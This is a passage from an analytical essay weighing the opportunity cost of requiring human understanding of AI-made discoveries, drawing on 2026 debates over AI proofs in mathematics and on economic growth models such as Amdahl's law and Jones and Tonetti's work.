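Carter, a computational biologist, gives another reason to think the loss might be small in *The Legibility Problem* (2026). Carter argues that a discovery is useful only once it becomes something like a therapy, a material or a policy, so laboratories, clinics and regulators have to be able to work with it. AI systems might come to express their findings in concepts that people do not share, or in forms that suit other AIs, and institutions could then be unable to interpret them. If nobody could use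 those findings anyway, nothing would be lost by requiring human understanding.

Caution about unfamiliar models also slows adoption. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the use of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind its invention, partly because less intelligible models are harder to validate.

But a discovery can be legible, meaning that a competent person can follow and assess it, even if no one knows why it holds. Carter's example is metformin, a diabetes drug. People have taken it for over 70 years, but scientists still do not fully understand how it works. Doctors can prescribe it because its makers can state what the pill contains, how much to take and what happened to patients who took it. An AI could propose a new molecule just as plainly without explaining why it works. Carter notes that metformin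 emerged from a long series of human experiments, which an AI's discovery might lack, but people could run trials of the AI's molecule too. Carter's claim therefore supports the checking rule more than the understanding requirement. The essay also leaves open how much people need to know before they can act on an AI's discovery.

### Experiments or attention

When people say that science moves slowly, they sometimes mean that experiments take time and sometimes that scientists need time to think. The difference determines whether requiring human understanding slows research. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 drug candidates a year and a laboratory's biologists have time to understand 50 of them. If the laboratory can test only 20, experiments are the bottleneck, and the requirement does not slow the work because the biologists can understand more candidates than the laboratory can test. If the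 laboratory can test 200, the biologists' attention is the bottleneck, and the requirement leaves three quarters of the testing capacity unused.

Anyone who gives this reply concedes the main point when human attention is the bottleneck, because AI could remove that limit and requiring human understanding would keep it in place. Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's case has this problem because it depends on how many papers a scientist can read. Blekhman's mouse colonies are a better argument for the requirement because mice would take as long to breed with or without it.

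Even then, the requirement can keep a laboratory from testing the best candidates. A laboratory with room for 20 tests would like to run the best 20 of the 1,000, but under the requirement it has to choose from the 50 that its biologists understand. A commenter on Blekhman's post noted that if candidates multiply faster than laboratories can test them, the choice of tests will depend more on how the candidates are ranked. The biologists could miss fewer of the best candidates by studying the 50 that the AI ranks highest. This would fail if those were also the candidates that people found hardest to understand.

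The main bottleneck differs between fields. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on the limits of discovery with AI, compares three cases. A proof checker can confirm a mathematical proof mechanically, so human understanding is almost all that could delay its use. A new molecule needs laboratory work or simulations, which can give wrong answers. A hypothesis at the frontier of science might need years of experiments or instruments that do not exist yet. Requiring human understanding would probably add the most delay, relative to the rest of the process, in mathematics and the least where scientists must wait for new instruments.

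Several recent papers suggest that attention is growing scarcer. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) warns that AI can produce candidate results faster than experts can review them. *Epistemic Throughput* (2026) models people who skim many results with little effort but can check only a few carefully, so the outcome depends on how well they skim.

These papers mostly describe a shortage of time to check results, which would slow the checking rule too. But software could do some of the checking. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) proposes a system that translates claims and data into Lean and then checks the reasoning automatically, while people approve the assumptions and review the conclusions. If such systems worked well, the checking rule would become much faster, but the understanding requirement would still take up a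 person's time for every discovery, so the difference in speed between the two rules would grow.

Defenders can answer that AI could also give scientists more time to understand results. *AI won't fix a broken system* (Requarth, 2026) cites an estimate by Mike Lauer, a former official at the US National Institutes of Health, that American scientists spend about 45% of their time on administration. If AI did all of it, they would have about 1.8 times as many hours for science. The requirement would allow this, since an AI that fills in a grant form is not using a discovery. But scientists could make this gain only once, and it would not be enough if AI went on to produce ten times as many results worth understanding.

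### Whether the other limits will last

The history of slow progress is also a poor guide to opportunity cost. The evidence Narayanan and Kapoor cite comes mainly from a time when every paper needed a human writer and human readers. It shows how fast science moves when people do the thinking, so it helps to estimate U but not V. Records of how long letters took by horse would not have shown how much time the telegraph could save. A reader of their essay on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly complained that it discusses AI much like the models of July 2025, while the forecasts it disputes are about far more capable systems.

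Defenders can reply that some of the old limits come from nature rather than people. Cells will not divide faster because an AI designed the experiment. This is a good answer. It makes Amodei's list more useful to them than the statistics on papers, because the list covers delays that would remain without the requirement.

Amodei, however, expects many of those delays to shrink as AI increasingly finds ways around the other limits that constrain it at first. For example, scientists might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from animals, or design clinical trials that need fewer patients. He suggests that a very effective drug could get through the whole process in about a year. If people need six months to understand a new drug before testing starts, that is about 5% of the total time when testing takes ten years, but a third when it takes one. Requiring human understanding could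 therefore slow drug development by a much larger proportion, even if people understood new drugs as quickly as before.

Blekhman describes a San Francisco startup, Capable, that has already removed some of the delay. It announced a laboratory that can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs with AI, and much of the speed comes from having its own animal facility, preapproved protocols and veterinarians on standby. Blekhman concludes that AI will speed up science only if institutions reorganize around it. Institutions took a long time to reorganize around computers, which did not visibly raise productivity until the late 1990s, more than a decade after economists noticed that the gains were missing.

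Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take a similar position. They regard advanced AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects. If they are right, people may have many years to get better at understanding AI's discoveries before understanding becomes the slowest step. But Kapoor and colleagues want to ease the other bottlenecks. They treat them as the starting point for analysis and ask, for instance, how computer simulations and new regulatory processes could speed up drug testing. If such reforms succeeded, requiring human understanding would delay the benefits of AI's discoveries more.

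People might also learn to understand discoveries faster. Narayanan and Kapoor want developers to build tools that improve human understanding, and Carter wants AI systems dedicated to explaining discoveries instead of making them. If such tools improve as quickly as laboratories and regulators do, understanding may never become the slowest step, but if they improve more slowly, it will take up a growing share of the time between a discovery and its use.

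## The view that understanding is itself part of the value

Estimates of U and V usually count things like cures, products and output, and include understanding only as a step that takes time. Many mathematicians and some scientists object that this leaves out part of what research is for. If people value knowing why a theorem is true, they lose something when the explanation is skipped, and the opportunity cost of requiring understanding is smaller than these estimates suggest.

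The earlier definition can take this into account. Let P be the practical value that people get from AI's discoveries, and E the value they place on understanding those discoveries. The opportunity cost is then

V − U = (P_V − P_U) − (E_U − E_V),

where the subscript V marks the world without the requirement and U the world with it. Suppose practical value is 100 without the requirement and 40 with it. Someone who prices understanding at zero puts the cost at 60. If understanding is worth 20 with the requirement and 5 without it, the cost falls to 45. The loss disappears only if the requirement adds at least 60 units' worth of understanding.

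E covers understanding as something people want for its own sake. But understanding also leads people to new questions, gives them methods that work on other problems and helps them catch errors. Those benefits eventually raise P, sometimes decades later, so an estimate that covers only a few years will miss many of them.

### Understanding as an end

Bill Thurston, a geometer who won the Fields Medal, wrote that the "product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." On Thurston's view, a correct proof that nobody understands is unfinished work, even if many other theorems follow from it. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), an essay on what AI may do to mathematics, uses Thurston's line as its motto. *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026) likewise describes the primary goal of mathematics as expanding human understanding.

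Other mathematicians want answers more than understanding. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum from mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems, and value concepts because they help, to those who mainly want concepts, and value problems because they lead to them. Gowers, also a Fields medalist, thinks the field has benefited from having both. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, goes further in one of Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), calling understanding "in some sense, a luxury." He argues that anyone who believes that mathematical truths exist independently of people should welcome a machine that finds useful ones.

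Since this is partly a disagreement about what people want, E has no single correct size. It is probably largest, relative to P, in pure mathematics. The woman with a risk score of 2.4% wants her doctors to find any cancer early, and she might give up very little chance of that to learn why her score is high. The number of people who benefit matters too. A cure can help millions, but few people can follow research in number theory. Some of its ideas do reach textbooks and, after a century or more, the general public.

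### The dispute over AI proofs in 2026

Mathematicians had to decide how much they valued understanding when AI began to prove famous conjectures without it. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (June 2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, aims to protect a tradition in which a proof gives certainty and also helps people understand. It says that its values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results," a phrase that profbachman's *The Leiden Declaration* highlights. That comes close to accepting slower results as a consequence of requiring human understanding, at least within mathematics.

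In September, OpenAI released a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, then published a declaration by 25 Fields medalists, including himself. They argue that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign that somebody had found new ideas, which other mathematicians would discuss and simplify until a student could learn them from a textbook. AI companies now treat the problems as benchmarks and can solve them without the rest of this process. The medalists fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could destroy the conditions that produce new ideas. They add that years of work on hard problems teach people to ask new questions, which they may not learn to do if a machine does the work. By 16 September the declaration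 had more than 7,200 signatures.

OpenAI posted 722 more manuscripts on 6 October, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reported that the company withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. Most of the results came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine article summarized in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

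On 20 November, the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. Alpöge released the proof as code for the proof checker Lean, without a paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had accepted the proof.

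The code for the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is 17 million lines long and has no comments. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that it contains about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof in full. Alpöge first said that a version in ordinary prose would be more than 250,000 pages long, but later called that figure a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real figure as 60,000. Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in computer-checked mathematics, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true," a remark quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), an essay on what mathematicians are now for.

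Alpöge's four-page note outlines the argument and traces it back to Stepanov's method, which proved a related statement using polynomials that vanish to a high order at chosen points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing to a high order, and the decisive idea, which Alpöge credits to Claude, was a way to imitate it. A specialist who reads the note learns roughly what kind of argument it is, but could not reconstruct the proof or judge which parts are essential.

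De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, explain why such a proof might disappoint even people who are certain it is correct. Proofs have traditionally been intelligible, so one mathematician could grasp another's idea and pass it on. They also let readers believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because a reader could in principle check every step alone. Mathematicians have long treated the formal proof, with every inference spelled out, as the ideal that ordinary proofs approximate. De Toffoli and Duede suggest that the flood of AI-generated formal proofs may lead mathematicians to reconsider that ideal.

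Their point about trust is weaker than their point about ideas. Anyone with enough computing power can rerun the check of Alpöge's proof, so accepting the proof does not require trusting Anthropic. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians already rely on one another outside their own specialties. Nguyen's example is the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is spread over thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. But different specialists understood different parts, and a student who got stuck could ask one of them. When Alpöge released his code, nobody could answer such questions about large parts of the argument.

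STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each paper submitted for 2027 to come with a video in which an author explains the work. The program committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The rule is narrower than the understanding requirement. One author must understand a result before the conference considers it, but anyone may use a result that the conference turns away.

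### What people learn from unsolved problems

The medalists base their claim that problems produce more than answers mostly on personal experience. In *Care for a little more AI?* (2026), Hugo Duminil-Copin, a percolation theorist who signed the declaration, describes in detail his years of work on a conjecture that he never proved.

Percolation models how a fluid spreads through porous material. The material is represented by an endless grid of pipes, each of which is open with probability p. When p is small, water poured in at one point reaches only a limited region. Above a critical value, p_c, the open pipes include an infinite connected network, and θ(p) is the probability that a given point belongs to it. The conjecture, θ(p_c) = 0, is that no such network exists at exactly p_c.

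Duminil-Copin returned to this conjecture regularly early in his career. He met Vincent Tassion, his main coauthor in percolation theory, because both were trying to solve the same simplified version. He began working with Michael Aizenman while trying to prove a counterpart for the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism. Together with Vladas Sidoravicius, they proved it and revived the random-current representation, a tool Aizenman had helped develop in the 1980s. The tool is now used by many other mathematicians and has led to solutions of many other problems, including a proof that the Ising model is "trivial" in four dimensions, meaning roughly that at large scales it behaves like a much simpler model without interactions. Duminil-Copin adds that his failed attempts produced dozens of ideas that he reused elsewhere.

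Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, doubts this kind of argument because the most famous problems are so old that any benefits from working on them should have arrived by now. Duminil-Copin's experience suggests otherwise, since the percolation conjecture was already decades old when he took it up. But he is one of the most successful mathematicians of his generation. Others may have spent as long on the conjecture and gained little, and they have less reason to write essays about their experience.

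His example also supports the understanding requirement less directly than it seems to, because he benefited from working on an open problem, and the requirement does not keep problems open. In August 2026 he thought AI would probably prove the conjecture before people did. If it does, young researchers will lose the open problem even if mathematicians refuse to use the theorem until they understand the proof. Keeping the problem open would require a different rule, one that stopped AI from solving certain problems or companies from announcing the solutions.

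Bessis offers better evidence for the value of understanding, drawn from one of his own results. He considers a theorem from an old, unpublished paper his second-best result, though he found it easy to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it simple to state. Other mathematicians included those definitions in a 700-page book, and one of them was key to Bessis's solution of a well-known conjecture in his field. Someone who had received only the theorem and a certificate that it was true would have missed the part that proved most useful.

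An AI might produce good definitions as well as theorems. Claude's substitute for vanishing polynomials could be such an idea. 刘 (2026), in the Chinese news report *黎曼猜想证明获认证*, writes that James Maynard, another of the 25 medalists, thinks the proof could become one of the most important achievements in mathematical research if people come to understand the ideas behind it. In that case, much of its practical value would also depend on someone extracting those ideas.

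### Accurate predictions without an explanation

Mathematicians need human understanding least for catching errors, because a proof checker will reject a faulty step that a human reader might miss. AI can also help find errors in ordinary proofs. On the day Alpöge released his code, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, also appeared, offering a proof of the same hypothesis. Torres reports that readers using AI models pointed out problems in it within hours.

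Other sciences have no equivalent of Lean, so explanations matter more for finding mistakes. Researchers discovered that Mirai was partly responding to skin markers and biopsy clips only because they looked at what it had learned. A hospital that tested only the model's accuracy could have missed this, and the model might then have done worse at a hospital that used different markers.

The orbit-predicting network that Narayanan and Kapoor cite shows how large the gap between prediction and explanation can be. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravity. They trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, then searched for a simple formula that matched those outputs. In Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the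 distance between them. The formulas they recovered looked nothing like this and differed between samples of simulated solar systems. The network seemed to have learned a collection of shortcuts that worked for orbits.

People who know Newton's law can also use it to work out the tides or the path of a spacecraft. Shortcuts for predicting orbits do not transfer this way, so a science that relied on them would lose P as well as E. The experiment used one kind of network and a narrow set of data, and more capable systems may do better.

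The same result is awkward for microscope AI. A researcher who looked inside this network hoping to learn physics would have found no law of gravity. If people followed the understanding requirement strictly, they would also have to give up the network's accurate predictions, since nobody could say why they were right.

People may also think they understand more than they do, a danger that Messeri and Crockett (2024) call "illusions of understanding" in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*. Scientists who work with an accurate model may come to feel that they understand the phenomenon it models. They may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools. They may also treat a model as objective even though it reflects the choices of the people who built it and gathered its data. Messeri and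 Crockett fear that scientists will produce more but understand less, and become worse at noticing their own errors. They base their argument on earlier research into how people think and how science works, and did not test it on scientists using AI.

Their argument supports taking understanding seriously, but it also suggests the requirement would be hard to enforce. Somebody would have to judge whether people understood a discovery, and the person who wants to use it may be the worst judge. STOC's videos let other specialists judge for themselves. A company that wanted to sell a new material would need a similar outside check, which would take more time.

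### Using a result first and explaining it later

These examples show that people lose something when they skip understanding, but they don't rule out losses from requiring it. Mathematicians can often use a result now and study it later, as the meteorologists can with their unexplained forecasts.

Thousands of published papers in number theory assume the Riemann hypothesis. Once Alpöge's proof was certain, results whose only unproven assumption was the hypothesis became theorems, although nobody could explain why the hypothesis was true. Within two days, volunteers had combined his code with earlier work to obtain a computer-checked proof of Robin's inequality, a statement about the divisors of whole numbers. Under the understanding requirement, all these results would have to wait until people understood the proof. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to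 take years to distill the proof's ideas.

Waiting would not obviously help anyone understand the proof sooner. Using an unexplained result can even lead people to the explanation. Kepler found in the early 17th century that planets move in ellipses, but could not correctly explain why. Astronomers used his laws for decades before Newton relied on them to work out the law of gravity.

Nguyen argues that mathematicians have always built on theorems they did not fully understand, so building on machine-made ones adds to their tools. This is a convincing defense of using the results. People who use the results first and explain them later get all of P_V, and most of E_U if the explanation arrives. The opportunity cost of the requirement is then nearly as large as it was when understanding counted for nothing. Defenders of the requirement therefore need a reason to think that the explanation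 will not arrive.

### Whether anyone goes back to explain

The early signs are good for human understanding of the Riemann hypothesis proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes a talk at Cambridge that nearly overfilled the lecture theater. Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify the argument enormously, and he plans to write it up properly. Mathematicians did similar work on Grigori Perelman's terse papers of 2002 and 2003, which proved the Poincaré conjecture. Several teams spent about three years filling in the details.

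AI can also help with the explaining. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three results announced that November by how well people had "digested" them. The top-ranked result, on a simplified version of the equations for fluid flow, came with a human-readable proof that its three authors had written with a great deal of help from AI.

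These problems attract readers because they are famous, though. Bessis describes what can happen to a more obscure result. After leaving academia and founding a startup, he came up with his best theorem while preparing his last invited conference talk. He added it to his final slide as a remark, hoping that a young mathematician would write it up. He now thinks that claiming the result removed anyone's incentive to do so, because whoever wrote it up would not be the first to have found it. An AI that solves hundreds of problems in one day could have the same effect on a much larger scale.

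Time is probably not the main obstacle. If each of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release took one specialist three months to explain, the total would be 93 years of work, a little over 1% of what the 7,200 people who had signed the medalists' declaration could do in a year. They could manage that once, but not if a release of the same size arrived every week.

Motive is a bigger problem. Gans argues that nothing stops people from working on a problem whose answer they know, and that if the side benefits are as great as mathematicians believe, the missing prize should not matter much. Gowers's childhood offers some support for this. At about 11 he tried to prove that two cubes can never add up to another cube. He listed the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, took the differences between neighbors (7, 19, 37, 61), then the differences between those (12, 18, 24), and found that the next differences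 were always 6. He did not prove the theorem, but what he found later helped him understand polynomials better. Euler had proved the result more than 200 years earlier, so Gowers did not need an open problem to learn from. But he did not know about Euler's proof, and he might not have tried if he had.

Gans concedes that the direct incentive is gone. The side benefits also go largely to other people. Many mathematicians benefited from the random-current representation, but a young researcher who needs a job has to consider what a hiring committee will count. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich whose reply appears alongside Nguyen's, blames mathematics itself. Its institutions rewarded people for publishing papers long before AI could write them, and Doğan finds it strange to blame machines for becoming good at what universities chose to measure. Bessis remembers an unwritten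 code under which mathematicians got no credit for definitions and lost standing for explaining other people's work.

Mathematicians can change what they reward. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes that universities credit "motivated explanations" as they have credited new proofs. In a summer 2026 lecture, Tao argued for putting less emphasis on being first and more on digesting proofs, which includes finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof."

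The understanding requirement would also create an incentive to explain results. If nobody could build on the Riemann hypothesis until somebody had explained the proof, every number theorist who needed it would have a reason to help. This incentive would be stronger the more people wanted to use a result, but widely needed results tend to attract explanations anyway. It would do little for the obscure results that are most likely to go unexplained, because hardly anyone would be waiting to use them.

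## Rough models of how much value is lost

The arguments about work, grasp and delay each describe one part of the opportunity cost. Four simple models can show how these parts combine and what would have to be true for the loss to be small. The models cover only practical value, and inputs without a source are illustrative. They can't determine whether a given loss is worth accepting, because that also depends on how much risk the requirement removes.

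### Adding up the losses

The simplest model divides AI's potential value into a part that comes through knowledge and a part that does not. It needs four inputs, each between 0 and 1:

- a is the share of the value that never passes through knowledge, such as work that AI would do itself.
- u is the share of the remaining value that people could come to understand.
- d is the fraction of that understandable value that survives the delay while people learn.
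- r is the fraction of a that people recover by building systems from what they have learned.

The retained share is then

(1 − a)·u·d + a·r.

Suppose that a = 0.6, u = 0.5 and d = 0.8. Knowledge then accounts for 40% of AI's potential value, people can understand half of that, and delay removes a fifth of the value of what they understand. If they build nothing from this knowledge (r = 0), they keep 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 16%, of the total. If they build systems that recover half of the other 60% (r = 0.5), they keep another 30%, which makes 46%. Someone more hopeful about knowledge might choose a = 0.2 and u = d = 0.9. People would then keep 65% even with r = 0, but they would still lose about a third of the value.

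Epoch AI's growth figures suggest that *a* is roughly 0.8 if only R&D counts as knowledge and roughly 0.6 if all growth in total factor productivity does.

d depends on how long people take to understand a discovery and how quickly it loses its value. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a wait of four and a half years gives a d of about 0.8. A wait of 75 years, roughly how long aspirin would have been delayed, gives about 0.02. The same wait lowers d more when a later discovery soon replaces the first. If a chip design would be useful for five years and engineers need four years to understand it, d is only 0.2.

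The value of u may fall over time. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, distinguish verified findings, which have passed accepted checks, from understood ones, which scientists can also explain, defend and contest. They expect the understood share to shrink if AI's output grows faster than people can absorb it. Suppose scientists can understand 1,000 findings a year and all findings are equally valuable. Then u is 0.5 when AI produces 2,000 findings a year and 0.1 when it produces 10,000. Heidari and Mohseni would avoid most of the loss by letting people use verified findings while others work on explaining them. They accept that money spent explaining results that already work can't be spent finding new ones.

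The value of r is harder to choose, because it partly depends on u. If people don't understand how a robot hand grips, they can't design one that grips as well. In the worst case, every system they build needs knowledge as difficult as the rest, and neither r nor the retained share can exceed u·d, which is 40% in the first example. The 46% figure therefore holds only if people can build useful systems with just the easier half of what AI knows, or if some of the work needs no new knowledge.

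The second possibility is realistic under the understanding requirement, because agents could still do routine work such as processing insurance claims. If r includes such work, and the work makes up 70% of a, the retained share in the first example rises to at least 58%. The possibility is not realistic under microscope AI, because people would have to build all the systems that do this work from what they had learned.

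In this formula, raising a lowers the retained share only if r is smaller than u·d. If people recover routine work about as well as they recover knowledge, the economists' dispute over the value of a makes little difference, because the retained share is about the same whether AI's value comes mostly from research or mostly from automation.

### Amdahl's law

The single number d hides the reason for the delay, which Amdahl's law can make explicit. If AI makes a fraction f of a project s times faster, the whole project becomes

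1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. In an example from *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, f is 0.2 and s is 20, so the project becomes only 1.235 times faster.

To apply this to the requirement, let b be the share of current project time that trials or experiments take up, and h the share that people would need to understand the discovery. Suppose AI makes everything else instant. Without the requirement, the project takes b of its former time, so it runs 1/b times as fast as before. With the requirement, it takes b + h. The requirement therefore loses

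h / (b + h)

of the attainable speed.

| Project | b | h | Speed without the requirement | Speed with it | Loss | Loss if people study during trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial-bound | 0.5 | 0.05 | 2× | 1.8× | 9% | 0% |
| Mathematics-like | 0.02 | 0.3 | 50× | 3.1× | 94% | 93% |
| Trial-bound, after trials speed up | 0.05 | 0.05 | 20× | 10× | 50% | 0% |

The loss depends only on the ratio of h to b, so it rises from 9% to 50% when the trials become ten times shorter. Although patients would give up much more in the last row, they would still be much better off, since drugs would arrive ten times as fast as they do today instead of 1.8 times.

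The fall in b is plausible for at least some delays. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes AI systems that search health records for patients who fit a clinical trial, which could shorten recruitment. The values of b and h that fit each real field are a separate question.

The final column assumes that people can study a discovery while its trials run, like the biologists waiting for their mice to breed. The project then takes as long as the slower of the two activities, so the requirement adds time only if h is greater than b. If people can do only half of the studying during the trials, the loss still falls from 9% to about 5% in the first row and from 50% to 33% in the last. *Between Spark and Silicon* also notes that overlapping the generation and checking of designs can shorten a project without reducing the total work. Mathematicians gain almost nothing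 from overlap, because a proof checker finishes long before they do.

Even if the rule allows trials of unexplained discoveries, a laboratory might not have enough scientists to study the discoveries while the trials run. If nine out of ten drug candidates fail, scientists who wait for the results have to study only one in ten. Scientists who study the candidates during the trials finish sooner, but they have to study all ten, which is ten times as much work.

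The calculation also assumes that h stays the same as AI improves. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) argues that modern computers no longer fit the law's standard assumptions, which include a fixed split between the parts of a job. Research might not fit them either, because AI could change the size of projects as well as their speed.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models a task as many small decisions, some fraction of which are novel, meaning the AI cannot predict what its user wants. The user has to specify those decisions, check the output, correct errors and divide up the work, and each of these takes effort in proportion to the size of the task. In simulations where 30% of the decisions were novel, a more capable AI that corrected most of its own mistakes cut human effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36, but total effort still grew in proportion to the task. Liang acknowledges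 that this proportionality follows almost directly from the assumptions, so the simulations are not evidence for it.

If understanding works the same way, the requirement could slow larger discoveries much more than smaller ones. Suppose AI takes on mathematical projects ten times as large as before and h grows tenfold, from 0.3 to 3. With b still at 0.02, the requirement would eliminate more than 99% of the attainable speed. Each project would take three times as long as a typical project did before AI, though mathematicians might never have finished one of that size without AI. The 60,000-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis could be an example.

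However, effort might grow more slowly than length. Liang thinks the framework is most likely to fail if AI can learn during a task, because the share of novel decisions would then shrink as the work went on. A person reading a long proof also learns along the way, so if the argument uses the same few ideas throughout, the last thousand pages may take much less time than the first.

### Weak links in the economy

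Amdahl's law describes one project. Economists use a similar idea for whole economies, in which some tasks cannot easily replace others. Let Yᵢ be the output of task i, and Y total output. A common production function is

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Tasks are weak links when σ is below 1. At σ = 0.5, the formula simplifies to 1/Y = Σ 1/Yᵢ. With two tasks that each produce 2 units, Y is 1. If a machine then raises the first task's output to a million, Y rises only to about 2, because the second task still produces 2 units.

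Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that people have access to 100 million times more transistors than in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build this idea into a model of economic growth. One of their exercises assumes that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of current costs, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

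(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so at σ = 0.5, infinite productivity in software would raise GDP by only about 2%. The two economists also do the calculation for cognitive work, assuming it makes up a third of GDP. Infinite productivity there would raise GDP by about 19% at σ = 0.3 and by 50% at σ = 0.5, and would more than triple it at σ = 0.75.

Their full model lets firms automate more tasks over time, including those that produce new ideas. Automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation, so growth accelerates, but slowly, because people still do some of the tasks. In the January 2026 version, output is 4% higher by 2040 than it would be without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060. A one-time 25% rise in research productivity would make much of the gain arrive sooner, raising the gain after 20 years from 4% to 22%.

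These numbers are provisional. Jones and Tonetti cut the gain by 2060 to 13% in a March revision, and Charles Jones gave it as 15% in slides for a May talk. Both versions rely on ChatGPT's estimates of when firms automated each task, which the two economists call a "heroic measurement." If the true rate of automation was half the estimated rate, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines have improved than workers falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

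If they are right, the world cannot lose very much to the requirement before 2060, since the requirement cannot take away more than AI would have added. The most it could remove is the 19% gain, which is about 16% of the higher output. The retained share, U/V, could still be low, because the requirement could remove most of that small gain.

After that, the loss could become enormous. Another calibration in the March version assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always perform some essential tasks. Infinite income is not a forecast, but the exception matters because requiring human understanding would create a task that people must always perform.

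Jones and Tonetti also examine what happens when people keep 5% of tasks forever and machines become infinitely good at the rest. At σ = 0.3, output rises about 3.6-fold. Growth then slows to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, which they assume is 0.5% a year. In their slower calibration, the paths with and without permanent human tasks are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Keeping a task for people could therefore forgo almost no growth for decades, or most of the possible growth within one generation, depending on how fast machines improve at everything else.

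The comparison with the requirement is inexact because the requirement would limit new ideas, not all production. People could keep using every discovery they already understood, and machines could use those discoveries on a growing scale. But new ideas drive long-run growth in this model, so a permanent limit on how fast people could absorb them would eventually slow growth.

Past automation suggests that leaving tasks to people can greatly reduce growth. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of their growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023. The estimate is still 57% when the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is set to 0.1.

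### Critics of the slow forecast

Dominic Coey argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) that little in the model is specific to AI. A growth economist would have recognized its basic parts ten years ago, and its parameters come from decades in which AI did much less. Coey suggests changing the model so that companies direct research at whichever tasks are holding them back, AI could improve itself, digital workers could do jobs that only people do now, and better tools could make people faster at the jobs they keep.

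These suggestions would affect the requirement differently. Digital workers would raise V but could not understand discoveries for people. Directed research and better tools could raise U as well. If understanding became the slowest step, companies would have a strong reason to build AI that explains its discoveries, and h would fall. Coey acknowledges that proposing such changes is much easier than modeling them.

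Some economists have built models with faster growth. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson and colleagues model an economy where research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research. Automating research can then offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. *Bridging Distant Ideas* notes that growth in this model can explode even with bottlenecks, if automation advances quickly enough.

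The requirement would interfere with that condition. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes how, if the share of research tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly, those tasks take up a growing share of the cost of research and eventually set its overall pace. If people had to understand every discovery before anyone used it, the share of tasks that only people can do could never reach zero. The requirement would therefore cause the greatest loss in the models that predict the greatest benefits from AI.

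### Weak links in research

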